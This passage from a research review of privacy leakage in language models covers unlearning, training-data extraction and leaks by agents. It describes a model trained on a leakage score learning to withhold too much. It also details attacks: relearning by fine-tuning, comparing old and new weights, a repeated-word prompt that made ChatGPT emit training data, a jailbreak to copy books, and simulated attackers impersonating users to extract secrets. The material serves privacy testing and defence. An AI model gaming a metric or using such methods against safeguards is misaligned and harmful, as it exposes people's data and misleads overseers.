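The other control is to run the same attack on a model never trained on the data. In PrivUn, the Llama model trained only on the news produced 13.1% of the Enron details after three passes of fine-tuning. Many of these were probably guesses from people's names, and Llama may have seen some of the emails in pre-training. NPO's 56.8% is 44 percentage points higher after the same number of passes, so most of that recovery reflects information that survived unlearning. RMU's 18.3% is only 5 points higher and took ten passes, so it may not reflect any surviving information.

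On GPT-2 Large, the same control leads to the opposite conclusion. After fine-tuning, the model that had never been trained on the emails gave 42.1% of the details, nearly as many as the 46.7% from the one that had. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO gave 22.7% and 19.2%, less than the control that was never trained on the emails, so those recoveries are no evidence that the data survived. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say the results for this older model confirm that the weakness isn't specific to one architecture.

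Chen and colleagues also tested birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent and then fine-tuning, the model gave 26.2% of the details that the developer had targeted and 8.8% of the others, compared with 2.1% for the never-trained model. The 8.8% is the safer estimate because the fine-tuning samples may have come from the targeted group, which had only about 84 questions, and the attack could then have retaught many of the answers directly.

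### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Exact unlearning retrains the model without the deleted data, so the new weights contain nothing from it. Researchers usually judge other unlearning methods against this one. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that exact unlearning can still help an attacker who also has the old model, because the difference between the two versions indicates what the developer deleted.

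Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and can see both models' probabilities for the next token, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$. The attacker scores each token by

$$\log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

With $w = 1$, the formula reduces to the old model. A larger $w$ favours tokens that became less likely after the deletion. Suppose a token's probability fell from 0.2 to 0.05, while a rival's stayed at 0.3. The old model alone would pick the rival. With $w = 2$, the score is equivalent to $p_{\text{old}}^2 / p_{\text{new}}$, which gives 0.8 for the first token and 0.3 for the rival. A filter discards tokens to which the old model gave an extremely low probability, since the formula could otherwise favour nonsense.

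On news articles with Phi-1.5, the new model alone completed 0.4% of the deleted passages, the old model alone 10.1%, and the two together 22.4%. The gain from using both was smaller on Llama 2 7B, where the old model alone completed 38.4% and the two together 43.8%. Wu and colleagues also simulated medical records, with an attacker who might know a patient's name, birth date or visit date. The old model alone completed 14% of the deleted records, and the two together 21%.

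These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers chose $w$ by checking which value recovered the most true text. An attacker without that text would have to guess $w$. The two models also differed only in the deleted data, whereas a real update might change much else. Wu and colleagues tested this by training the new model on additional, unrelated data. Even ten times as much data as they had deleted reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding noise during retraining reduced it more, but enough noise to cancel the attacker's gain also erased most of what the model had learnt from fine-tuning.

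This doesn't mean exact unlearning failed to remove the data. Deeb and Roger's definition covers only the new weights, and the new model on its own revealed almost nothing. Testers have to specify in the threat model whether the attacker kept the old model.

### What matters for chat users, fine-tuning customers and open models

An attacker limited to a chat interface can reword questions, repeat them and put examples in the prompt. In PrivUn, such examples defeated DPO but recovered at most 0.5% of the targeted details after gradient ascent or NPO. Suppression may be good enough against this attacker. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle, but warn that it is hard to check that a model resists every possible prompt.

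An attacker with only chat access may also be able to learn what a developer deleted, even when the answers stay hidden. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues studied unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026). Using the data the model was supposed to keep, their black-box attack identified the forgotten people or other entities with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. People who asked a company to delete their data may want to keep that request private too.

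The relearning results matter whenever customers can fine-tune the model, which some companies allow without releasing the weights. A chat user can't do this, but the developer may fine-tune the model later for other reasons. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied safety or fairness training after unlearning in 48 combinations of model and method. Leakage rose in nine, and the largest rise undid 12.5% of the original improvement. The study ran each combination once and didn't attack the models, so a developer would still need to repeat the privacy test after an update.

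Once the weights are public, an attacker can use every method in this section, including reading the internal values and quantising the model. Comparing the versions from before and after unlearning is also easiest with open models, because anyone may have saved the old one. A chat service is exposed to that attack only if it reveals token probabilities and the attacker recorded them before the deletion. Unlearning an open model protects the data only from people who don't have the earlier version, since the old weights still contain the data.

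## What has stronger probing found in deployed chat models?

Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial chat models, so an outside tester who gets a plausible phone number from one usually can't tell whether the model memorised it or made it up. Researchers therefore often test these models with text that anyone can look up, especially published books. A tester with a copy of the book can check every word and report the result without exposing anyone's private details. The results are still relevant to privacy because a model memorises a novel and an email signature through the same training and stores both in the same weights.

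The rates for books don't apply to personal data, though. A model reproducing a novel can use each correct sentence as context for the next, while a phone number is only a few tokens long. Popular books also appear online many times, in whole or in part, but most people's contact details, like obscure novels, appear less often. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 books and found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it the models reproduced.

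### A chat model that looked private

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues first tested models that continue the text they are given. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and measured the share of its output in runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. Where the developer hadn't released the training data, they checked the output against nine terabytes of public web text instead. The shares ranged from 0.03% to 1.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, was at 0.85%.

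GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers tested as ChatGPT, answers a snippet instead of continuing it, so they asked it to write out the snippet and carry on from there. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were in copied passages, the lowest share of any model in the study. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that chat training had solved the copying problem.

The researchers then found that asking the model to repeat one word many times could make it drop its chat style. After a few hundred repetitions it often drifted into unrelated text, some of it copied exactly from training data. Copied text appeared about 150 times as often as with ordinary prompts, and about three times as often as in the output of the Instruct model. The most effective word yielded 164 times as much copied text as one of the least effective. Nasr and colleagues could not fully explain the effect,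 but they suspect that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents in training, causing the model to start a new text.

The researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 different passages of its training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. Their automatic matching missed about half of the copied text. In a sample of 494 outputs, it identified 70 as copied, while a manual web search identified 150. They estimate that an attacker with a larger budget could extract hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, about a gigabyte of text. This assumes ChatGPT would keep yielding new passages at the rate GPT-J did, which nobody has checked.

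Some of the output was personal, including one person's email signature with contact details. Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs and report that 16.9%, or about 2,500, contained memorised personal information. Yet they also say they recovered the details of dozens of people. Their definition may explain part of the gap, since it included web addresses, social media handles and names. A common name will turn up somewhere in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model memorised anything about anyone with that name. The attacker also couldn't choose whose details came out, so the 16.9% is not the risk to any particular person.

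Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023, worked with the company to mitigate it, and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. If OpenAI's fix only stopped this kind of request, the memorised passages were still in the weights.

### The standard test on a chat model

The same study shows that the usual test for memorisation can fail badly on a chat model. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already produced, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it could finish them. It gave the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and a nearly exact one in another 4%, so the test missed more than 90% of passages that the model had certainly memorised. The Instruct model finished 75% of the same passages exactly.

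The standard test, which prompts a model with the text that preceded a passage in its training data, is much more reliable on a model without chat training. Among a set of training passages for GPT-J, this test recovered 5,010. Prompting with random snippets recovered only 618 that the standard test had missed, even after the model generated hundreds of billions of tokens.

Ahmed and colleagues describe this test as the most common method both in research and in the reports that companies release with new models, and they cite Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and Meta's on Llama 3. They consider it generally ineffective on conversational models, which tend not to finish other people's sentences. A low rate in a release report is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whether it tested the base model or the chat model. A chat model may have a low rate only because it has learnt to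 converse.

Nasr and colleagues think that auditing the base model behind GPT-3.5 Turbo might not have been difficult. Only OpenAI could have done it, because it had not released that model.

### Whole books from commercial services

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. All four are now several generations old. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply matched enough of the next few words, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, its output indicated the end of the book, or they reached a request limit.

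Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers added a jailbreak that randomly changes the spelling, capitals and word order of the instruction and sends each version until one works, up to a limit of 10,000 per book. For the first Harry Potter novel, Claude needed 258 versions and GPT-4.1 needed 5,179. This method is closer to repeated sampling than to prompt search, because it doesn't use failed versions to choose new ones.

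The score, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in the right order in nearly unbroken matches of at least 100 words. This long minimum makes coincidental matches very unlikely, but it also means the score would not count a leaked phone number or address.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
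| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
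| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |

These are the paper's detailed figures. A dash means the paper gives no result. Its headline figures for the first Harry Potter novel are slightly higher, at 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

Some of the copies are nearly complete, but 34 of the 45 results are below 10%. The results also overstate what the method would recover from an ordinary book, because the researchers mostly picked titles that an open Llama model was already known to have memorised heavily. All four models failed at the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, and at the opening of a decoy novel published in July 2025, after the developers had collected their training data.

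Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they tuned Gemini's on the first Harry Potter novel, the only book it reproduced at length. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because of its refusals, and it usually stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers got more text when they started again from the first sentence of every chapter and retried refused requests, which could fail several times before succeeding.

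Results can also depend on which interface a tester uses. In an early trial with ChatGPT's web interface, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, but they could not do this reliably through the API they used for the main experiments.

The attacks were fairly cheap. Requesting the continuations of the first Harry Potter novel cost $1.37 with GPT-4.1, $2.44 with Gemini, $8.16 with Grok and about $120 with Claude, because its long conversations are expensive. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and found 90 days later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

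An attacker seeking personal data would rarely have these advantages. Someone extracting a famous novel can easily find its opening, then use each reply to prompt the next. Someone looking for a stranger's address has no known opening to start from and no long passage to extract piece by piece.

### Fine-tuning a chat model on other text

A customer who can fine-tune a chat model may be able to weaken its refusals without finding a jailbreak. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which his co-authors used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to extract parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. The attacker's training data need not contain the extracted text, as with relearning after unlearning.

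Liu and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They split books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and fine-tuned the models to turn the summaries back into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 responses per excerpt. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages from many unrelated authors. The longest unbroken passage from these three models was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row.

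The main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five words in any of the responses. The models fine-tuned on Murakami averaged 48.5% coverage on other authors' books. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.4% over all 81 books.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, but he argues that coverage is not a valid measure of memorisation. Researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter ones can easily be coincidence. The summaries make such short matches more likely because they give the model the names, the events and their order, and often some of the book's own phrases. Liu and colleagues discard any run of five words that also appears in the prompt, but a model can still produce a matching sentence by rearranging words scattered through the summary. Of the 243 combinations of book and model,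 24 had coverage between 20% and 51% but no match longer than 20 words in the excerpt the model was asked for.

Cooper co-wrote both the ChatGPT study and the study of the four commercial models, so he is defending a standard he helped to apply. But Liu and colleagues' own figures support him. A version of their paper that appears to postdate his criticism breaks coverage down by match length. For the models fine-tuned on Murakami, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in long matches of 50 words or more. These figures suggest that long matches account for about 3% of a typical book, though the share is far higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in long matches, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

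That version also mentions two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the models' responses for those unrelated books. These controls can show how often five-word phrases match by chance, but not how much the summaries gave away, because the models produced the responses for one book without the summary of another. Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more words with an excerpt led to longer matches, and found almost no relationship. This is useful evidence about each excerpt's longest match, but weaker evidence about the many short matches that make up most of the coverage. As a control, Cooper prefers running the whole procedure on decoys, in this case books published after the models were trained.

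In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories produced far less. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on familiar text reactivates what the model memorised earlier. Cooper points out that fine-tuning on real novels might also just make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose. The machine-written stories, he adds, raised GPT-4o's coverage of the book from 6.3% to 19.4% while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words, so coverage can evidently triple without any sign of more extraction.

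Llama 3.1 405B provides the clearest evidence that chat training had hidden text that was still in the weights, because Meta released the model both before and after chat training. Coverage reached 92% with the base model, which reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after chat training, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The coverage figures have the same weakness as before, but neither chance nor a short summary could explain a passage of 2,680 words.

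### From copied books to personal data

Cooper points out that in a copyright dispute, proof of memorisation or extraction doesn't by itself show that the output could replace the book for a reader. In the fine-tuning study, the output was a large collection of fragments, out of order and mixed with invented text. Someone would need the book both to write the summaries and to pick out the real passages. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o responses alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

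The same caution applies to privacy. Like the true-prefix attack, the fine-tuning method requires text that few attackers have but a developer's auditor does. The auditor can use the method to find information that the chat model would otherwise refuse to reveal. Neither book study measured how often a stranger could obtain a chosen person's details, but Liu and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning on text containing personal information had a similar reactivating effect.

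Fine-tuning also left one of Gemini's protections in place. The service often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book being copied, and this lowered some of Gemini's scores. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books to compare with the model's output. A company can do that fairly easily for bestsellers, but to protect phone numbers and home addresses the same way, it would have to keep a searchable record of them.

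## How well do assistants and agents protect information in their context?

An assistant with access to someone's email or medical records has to share some of that information. A hospital's billing agent must tell an insurer the diagnosis behind a claim, but sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer would be a serious leak. A judge that only checks whether a secret appears in the output can't distinguish these cases.

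Many researchers who test assistants take their definition of a leak from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. The theory holds that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it and for what purpose. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts the theory with a simple division of facts into public and private.

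A test therefore needs a label for each piece of information in each situation. Let $c$ be the situation, including the recipient and the purpose, and let $\psi_c(a)$ be 1 if the assistant may disclose item $a$ there and 0 if it may not. A response $r$ leaks if it discloses at least one item labelled 0:

$$\text{leak}(r, c) = \mathbf{1}[\,r \text{ discloses some } a \text{ with } \psi_c(a) = 0\,]$$

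These labels make scoring less certain than in tests for training data, where a scorer can check whether an email address matches a record. Deciding whether a funder should see a charity's bank balance takes judgement, and people disagree.

### Ordinary tasks without an attacker

In the mildest tests, nobody is trying to obtain the secret. PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Shao, Li and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model sensitive records and a loosely worded instruction from its user, then checks whether the email or message it writes contains sensitive details. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes PrivacyLens's main finding as a gap between the privacy norms that models state and what they do when carrying out instructions. Asking a model whether a disclosure would be acceptable therefore doesn't reliably show whether it would disclose the information during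 a task.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that remember facts from earlier conversations. Each invented user has more than 100 attributes, and an attribute may be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. For example, medical history does not belong in a loan application, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) notes. The abstract of *CIMemories* reports that leading models disclosed attributes inappropriately at rates of up to 69%.

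An assistant that seems to protect information in one email may still reveal a lot over a year of them, so the number of tasks matters here as the query budget does elsewhere. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran this benchmark on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and counted an attribute as leaked if the model revealed it in any task. The leak rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks, while a version trained with the paper's method stayed below 5%.

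Stored memories can also expose one user's requests to another. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used 30 prompts to recover 50 of the 200 past queries in a healthcare agent's memory.

PrivacyAlign covers newer models. Language models wrote its scenarios, each with a user, a story, the results of 3 to 14 tool calls and a few remembered facts. The model under test then writes the final message. In one scenario, a charity worker asks the model to write an email requesting a $12,500 grant, using budget figures from a banking app. The app also returns the charity's account balances, and GPT-5.5 included the checking account balance in its email to the funder.

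Tamber and colleagues collected judgements from 599 people on sample responses and gave them to two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as guidance. The judge models looked for leaks and for omissions of information the task needed. These are the average results on 200 test items when the model under test was also told to protect privacy.

| Model | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
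|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.6% | 35.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% | 16.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 32.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9% | 50.4% | 17.3% |

GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of items without the privacy instruction. Adding the instruction reduced leakage by less than half, and it made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B.

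Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked, so the 14.5% does not estimate how often GPT-5.5 leaks in everyday use. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges of its own responses. Even with perfect judging, a sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The human annotators agreed with each other on only 78.4% of leak labels, so a gap of three or four points between two models is weak evidence that one leaks less than the other.

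### Scoring well by leaving things out

A model can get a perfect leakage score by sending an empty message. Training can push a model towards doing this, so Tamber and colleagues had to penalise very short responses.

Even with that penalty, one of their training methods taught models to withhold too much. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model from Nvidia, originally leaked in 52.9% of items when given the privacy instruction. Tamber and colleagues trained it with a reward model based on people's preferences and leak labels, but not their omission labels. Leaks fell to 18.1%, about the same as for GPT-5.4 mini. But omissions rose from 53.2% to 69.9%, and the share of responses with neither fault rose only from 21.6% to 23.0%. Counting only leaks would have shown a large improvement, even though the model had barely become more useful.

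Training with a different reward, from a judge that could read people's comments on each scenario, cut leaks to 17.8% and raised the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission to 33.7%. The omission rate was 55.5%, only slightly higher than before training. The omission figures are less reliable than the leak figures because annotators compared two responses without seeing the full records behind them, so they could easily miss something that both responses left out.

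Training can improve both task accuracy and privacy. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents whose individually harmless web searches can together reveal a company's private information. Training a small Qwen3 model to complete tasks without revealing such information raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1% and cut leakage from 34.0% to 6.5%. Training for the task alone increased leakage. *Privacy Collapse* similarly warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may include remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

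### The form of the request

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) varied the kind of request in *SSP-Bench* while keeping the type of secret the same. They put invented personal details into legal and medical documents and asked models to perform six tasks on the text, including summarising, paraphrasing and answering database-style queries. They counted a response as a leak if it contained the targeted details word for word.

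On average, models leaked the details in response to 93.9% of requests to paraphrase a record and 14.9% of database-style requests. Some models varied even more by type of request. GPT-5 never leaked the details in response to database-style requests but did so for 93.4% of paraphrase requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 leaked them 0.1% of the time when asked to redact a document and 99.6% of the time when asked to paraphrase one. Deniz and colleagues think that a paraphrasing task gives no sign of harmful intent, whereas the format of a database query prompts the model to apply its privacy rules.

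An average over the six forms depends heavily on which forms the tester includes. DeepSeek-R1 withheld private details in 84.7% of cases on an older fixed benchmark, the second-best result among the 14 models in the published comparison. On SSP-Bench, it scored 31.9% and ranked eleventh, and the best model, Claude 4.5, scored only 53.9%.

The 93.9% figure is hard to interpret in terms of contextual integrity. If a doctor pastes in a patient's record and asks for a clearer version, the patient's name probably belongs in the answer. The same output is a leak if the person asking has no right to the record. Counting exact matches doesn't distinguish these cases, so the result is strong evidence that models treat paraphrasing as safe, but weaker evidence that they disclose information to the wrong people.

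Deniz and colleagues also measured excessive refusal, but with a separate set of harmless questions. Those questions can't show whether a model that protects a record would still help someone entitled to use it. A better test would make the same paraphrasing request with an authorised and an unauthorised recipient, and score the model on the difference between its responses.

### Persuasion and changes of subject

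*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested whether pressure makes a model repeat private information from earlier in a conversation. In each of 1,000 scripted dialogues, a user mentions a phone number, email address, US Social Security number or credit card number. Up to six unrelated exchanges follow, and then a final probe asks for the information directly, gives a reason for needing it, or presses for it urgently. The table shows how often each kind of probe succeeded.

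| Model | Direct question | With a reason | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3% | 40.5% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.1% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% |

Under pressure, GPT-OSS leaked less and Qwen leaked slightly more, while giving a reason for the request lowered leakage in both DeepSeek and Qwen. The differences within each model are statistically clear but small. Because each level of persuasion used standard wording, the differences may reflect those particular phrases rather than persuasion in general. A tester who assumed that a more forceful probe is always a stronger attack would underestimate leakage from GPT-OSS. Leakage rates were higher when a dialogue counted as leaking if any of its three probes worked, ranging from 38.7% for DeepSeek to 54.6% for Qwen.

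The type of secret mattered far more. GPT-OSS gave out 78.2% of the email addresses and none of the credit card numbers. Maldonado Romero concludes that the models respond to the format of a secret more than to whether someone shared it in confidence. The unrelated exchanges had little effect, although six of them fill only a small part of a modern model's context.

These rates have the same weakness as the paraphrasing result. A user who mentions an email address and later asks for it should normally get it back. Maldonado Romero is concerned with shared sessions and with instructions hidden in documents or tool results, where the request comes from someone else. A model has no good reason to refuse unless the conversation gives some sign that someone else is asking.

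### Attackers who adapt during a conversation

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) replaced scripted probes, which don't adapt to what the model has already revealed, with an attacker that reads each answer before choosing its next question. They call the method Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL).

The agent under attack has a task, a person's profile, and labels showing which attributes in the profile it may reveal. The labels make the privacy norms clear, so a leak means the agent failed to follow explicit instructions. In one scenario, the agent represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim, and an attacker posing as the insurer tries to get the patient's family medical history. In the other, the agent arranges a job interview, and the attacker tries to learn about the candidate's confidential meetings or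 other interviews.

At each turn, one part of the attacker plans and another writes a message that fits the plan and sounds like part of the task. Das and colleagues compared a planner that divides the work into several smaller goals with one that chooses only the next move. A separate judge with access to the secret stops the conversation when the agent reveals it. The conversation also ends when the task is complete or after 100 turns. Das and colleagues say that the attacker can't see the profile, although one of their formulas lists it among the planner's inputs, presumably by mistake.

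The new attacker that chose one move at a time obtained the family history of 15 out of 20 patients (75%), and the new attacker with several goals obtained 13 (65%). An earlier attack that sent unconnected single messages, with as many attempts as the others had turns, obtained three. An earlier conversational attack obtained 11, only two to four fewer than the new attackers. The difference was clearer in the interview scenario, where both earlier attacks failed every time and the new ones succeeded for 35% to 55% of candidates, depending on the attacker and the secret.

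When Das and colleagues replaced the attacker with an ordinary user, the agent usually finished its task within two to five turns and leaked nothing. In two interview cases it refused too much. The comparison shows that the attacker's questions caused the leaks, and that a short, friendly conversation is a poor test of an agent's privacy protections.

Attackers mostly put off finishing the task, so an operator might reduce leakage by ending unusually long conversations. This would work better against the attacker with several goals. When its target was confidential meetings, that attacker's chance of success per turn peaked after 10 to 20 turns. The other attacker was most effective early on, and either could start a new conversation if the service allowed it.

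Giving the attacker a larger model also increased the leakage. The attacker with several goals obtained 11 of the 20 family histories with an eight-billion-parameter model and 18 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues describe this as nearly double, which overstates a rise from 55% to 90%. Twenty patients is a small sample, but a tester who uses a weak attacking model could easily conclude that an agent is safer than it is.

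### Searching over whole conversations

CMPL's attacker adapts within one conversation. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) also improve both the attacker's and the defender's instructions from one conversation to the next.

The simulation has three agents, whose roles come from contextual integrity. The data subject gives sensitive information to the data sender. The data recipient is the attacker and tries to get that information from the sender. The agents communicate through imitation versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. A judge model checks every action by the sender for sensitive items.

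The score, leak velocity, takes account of speed. If the sender reveals item $i$ in its $l_i$-th action, and there are $K$ items, the score is equivalent to

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\log l_i}$$

Leak velocity gives an item that never leaks a score of 0. With natural logarithms, an item scores 1 if it leaks immediately, 0.59 if it leaks in the second action and 0.30 if it leaks in the tenth. Because later leaks score lower, leak velocity understates the share of conversations that leak, which was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the basic simulations.

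Zhang and Yang search for an attack separately in each scenario. They start with 30 versions of the attacker's instructions and simulate one conversation with each. They then run ten more simulations with the most promising version to check that its success wasn't luck. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the most revealing conversations and rewrites the instructions. When one version beats all earlier ones, the best conversations from the whole batch guide every rewrite. Ten steps use about 400 simulated conversations. Zhang and Yang then hold the attacks fixed and search in a similar way for one set of defender's instructions that works across all the scenarios.

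They did this on five scenarios with GPT-4.1 mini as both attacker and defender, and ran the winning instructions 20 more times to reduce the bias from picking a winner. They then applied the same defence to 100 other scenarios and used Gemini to adapt the attacks to each one.

| Stage | What changed | Leak velocity, 5 search scenarios | Leak velocity, 100 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Attacker simply asks | 3.4% | 31.2% |
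| First attack | Attacker invents consent and urgency | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| First defence | Defender waits for the subject's own consent | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Second attack | Attacker impersonates the subject | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| Second defence | Defender checks who sent each message | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The rise from 3.4% to 76.0% comes from five scenarios that Zhang and Yang chose because they had almost no leakage at first. On the 100 new scenarios, leak velocity started at 31.2%, even though the defender already had instructions to maintain high privacy standards, and rose to 49.4%. The new scenarios are a better guide to the attack's typical effect, though they put the search at a slight disadvantage because it never optimised an attack for any of them. When Zhang and Yang used the most successful adapted attacks as examples for another attempt, the second attack's score rose from 17.6% to 32.4%.

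The first defence would have looked excellent if testing had stopped at 2.5%, but one more round of search for attacks raised that figure to 42.2%. The search found no third attack that did much damage to the second defence. Weaker models in the rewriting role found weaker attacks, so a stronger model might find one.

The attacks also worked on other defending models, though usually less well. The first attack raised leak velocity from 3.5% to 52.2% on the larger GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to 39.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defences transferred less reliably. The second defence eliminated leakage on GPT-4.1, but on the smaller GPT-4.1 nano the second attack still scored 16.1%, compared with 17.1% under the first defence. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models can't strictly follow such detailed instructions. A developer who changes the model behind an assistant would therefore need to retest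 its privacy instructions.

With simple instructions, replacing the attacker's model with the larger GPT-4.1 raised the score only slightly, from 31.2% to 33.0%. Replacing the defender's model nearly halved it, to 16.5%. This differs from the CMPL result, perhaps because CMPL's attacker plans over many turns, where a stronger model can help more.

These scores measure only leakage, so a defender that ignored every message would score 0%. Zhang and Yang evaluate helpfulness separately. Their second defence makes every legitimate request wait for the data subject's reply, which may be sensible for sharing a diagnosis but would be inconvenient for sharing a meeting time.

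### Do simulated attackers resemble real ones?

The search found tactics that are familiar from human fraud, which is some evidence that they are realistic. In the second attack, the recipient used its own account to send a message in the data subject's name. Zhang and Yang remark that this would never fool a person, but it often fooled the agents. A simulated attacker can therefore find attacks that a human tester might not think to try.

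Zhang and Yang acknowledge that their simulated environments lack the security safeguards and human oversight of some deployed systems. An email provider might flag the false sender, and an insurer's employee who asked a hospital about one claim for 100 turns would probably attract attention. Leakage could therefore be lower in practice.

The search also gives the attacker hundreds of practice conversations with an exact copy of the defender. A stranger would rarely get that chance with one person's privately configured assistant. This much practice is more realistic against a commercial assistant that thousands of people use with the same standard instructions, because an attacker can open an account and practise on their own copy.

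The rewriting model can also gain an unfair advantage by reading earlier successful conversations, which presumably contain the secret. It could pass part of the secret to the attacker, as REBEL's prompt writer did with the answers to its questions. The published attacks name only the type of information requested, such as a diagnosis, so such a leak probably explains little of the result. A tester could rule it out by changing the secret's value before the final runs.

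Simulated attackers may also be less effective than real ones. A person can telephone, look up the target's colleagues or wait a week before trying again, which a short exchange of simulated messages doesn't allow. To find out which difference matters more, a tester could give human attackers the same agent, background information and number of messages as the simulated attacker, and compare which secrets each recovers.

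## How can a test miss a leak, or report one that did not happen?

A privacy test misses a leak if the secret comes out in a form the judge doesn't recognise, or in a part of the output the judge never examines. It raises a false alarm if the judge accepts a wrong answer, or if the model gives the right answer but didn't get it from the data under test. A stronger attack misses fewer leaks but creates more opportunities for false alarms.

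### Near copies and paraphrases

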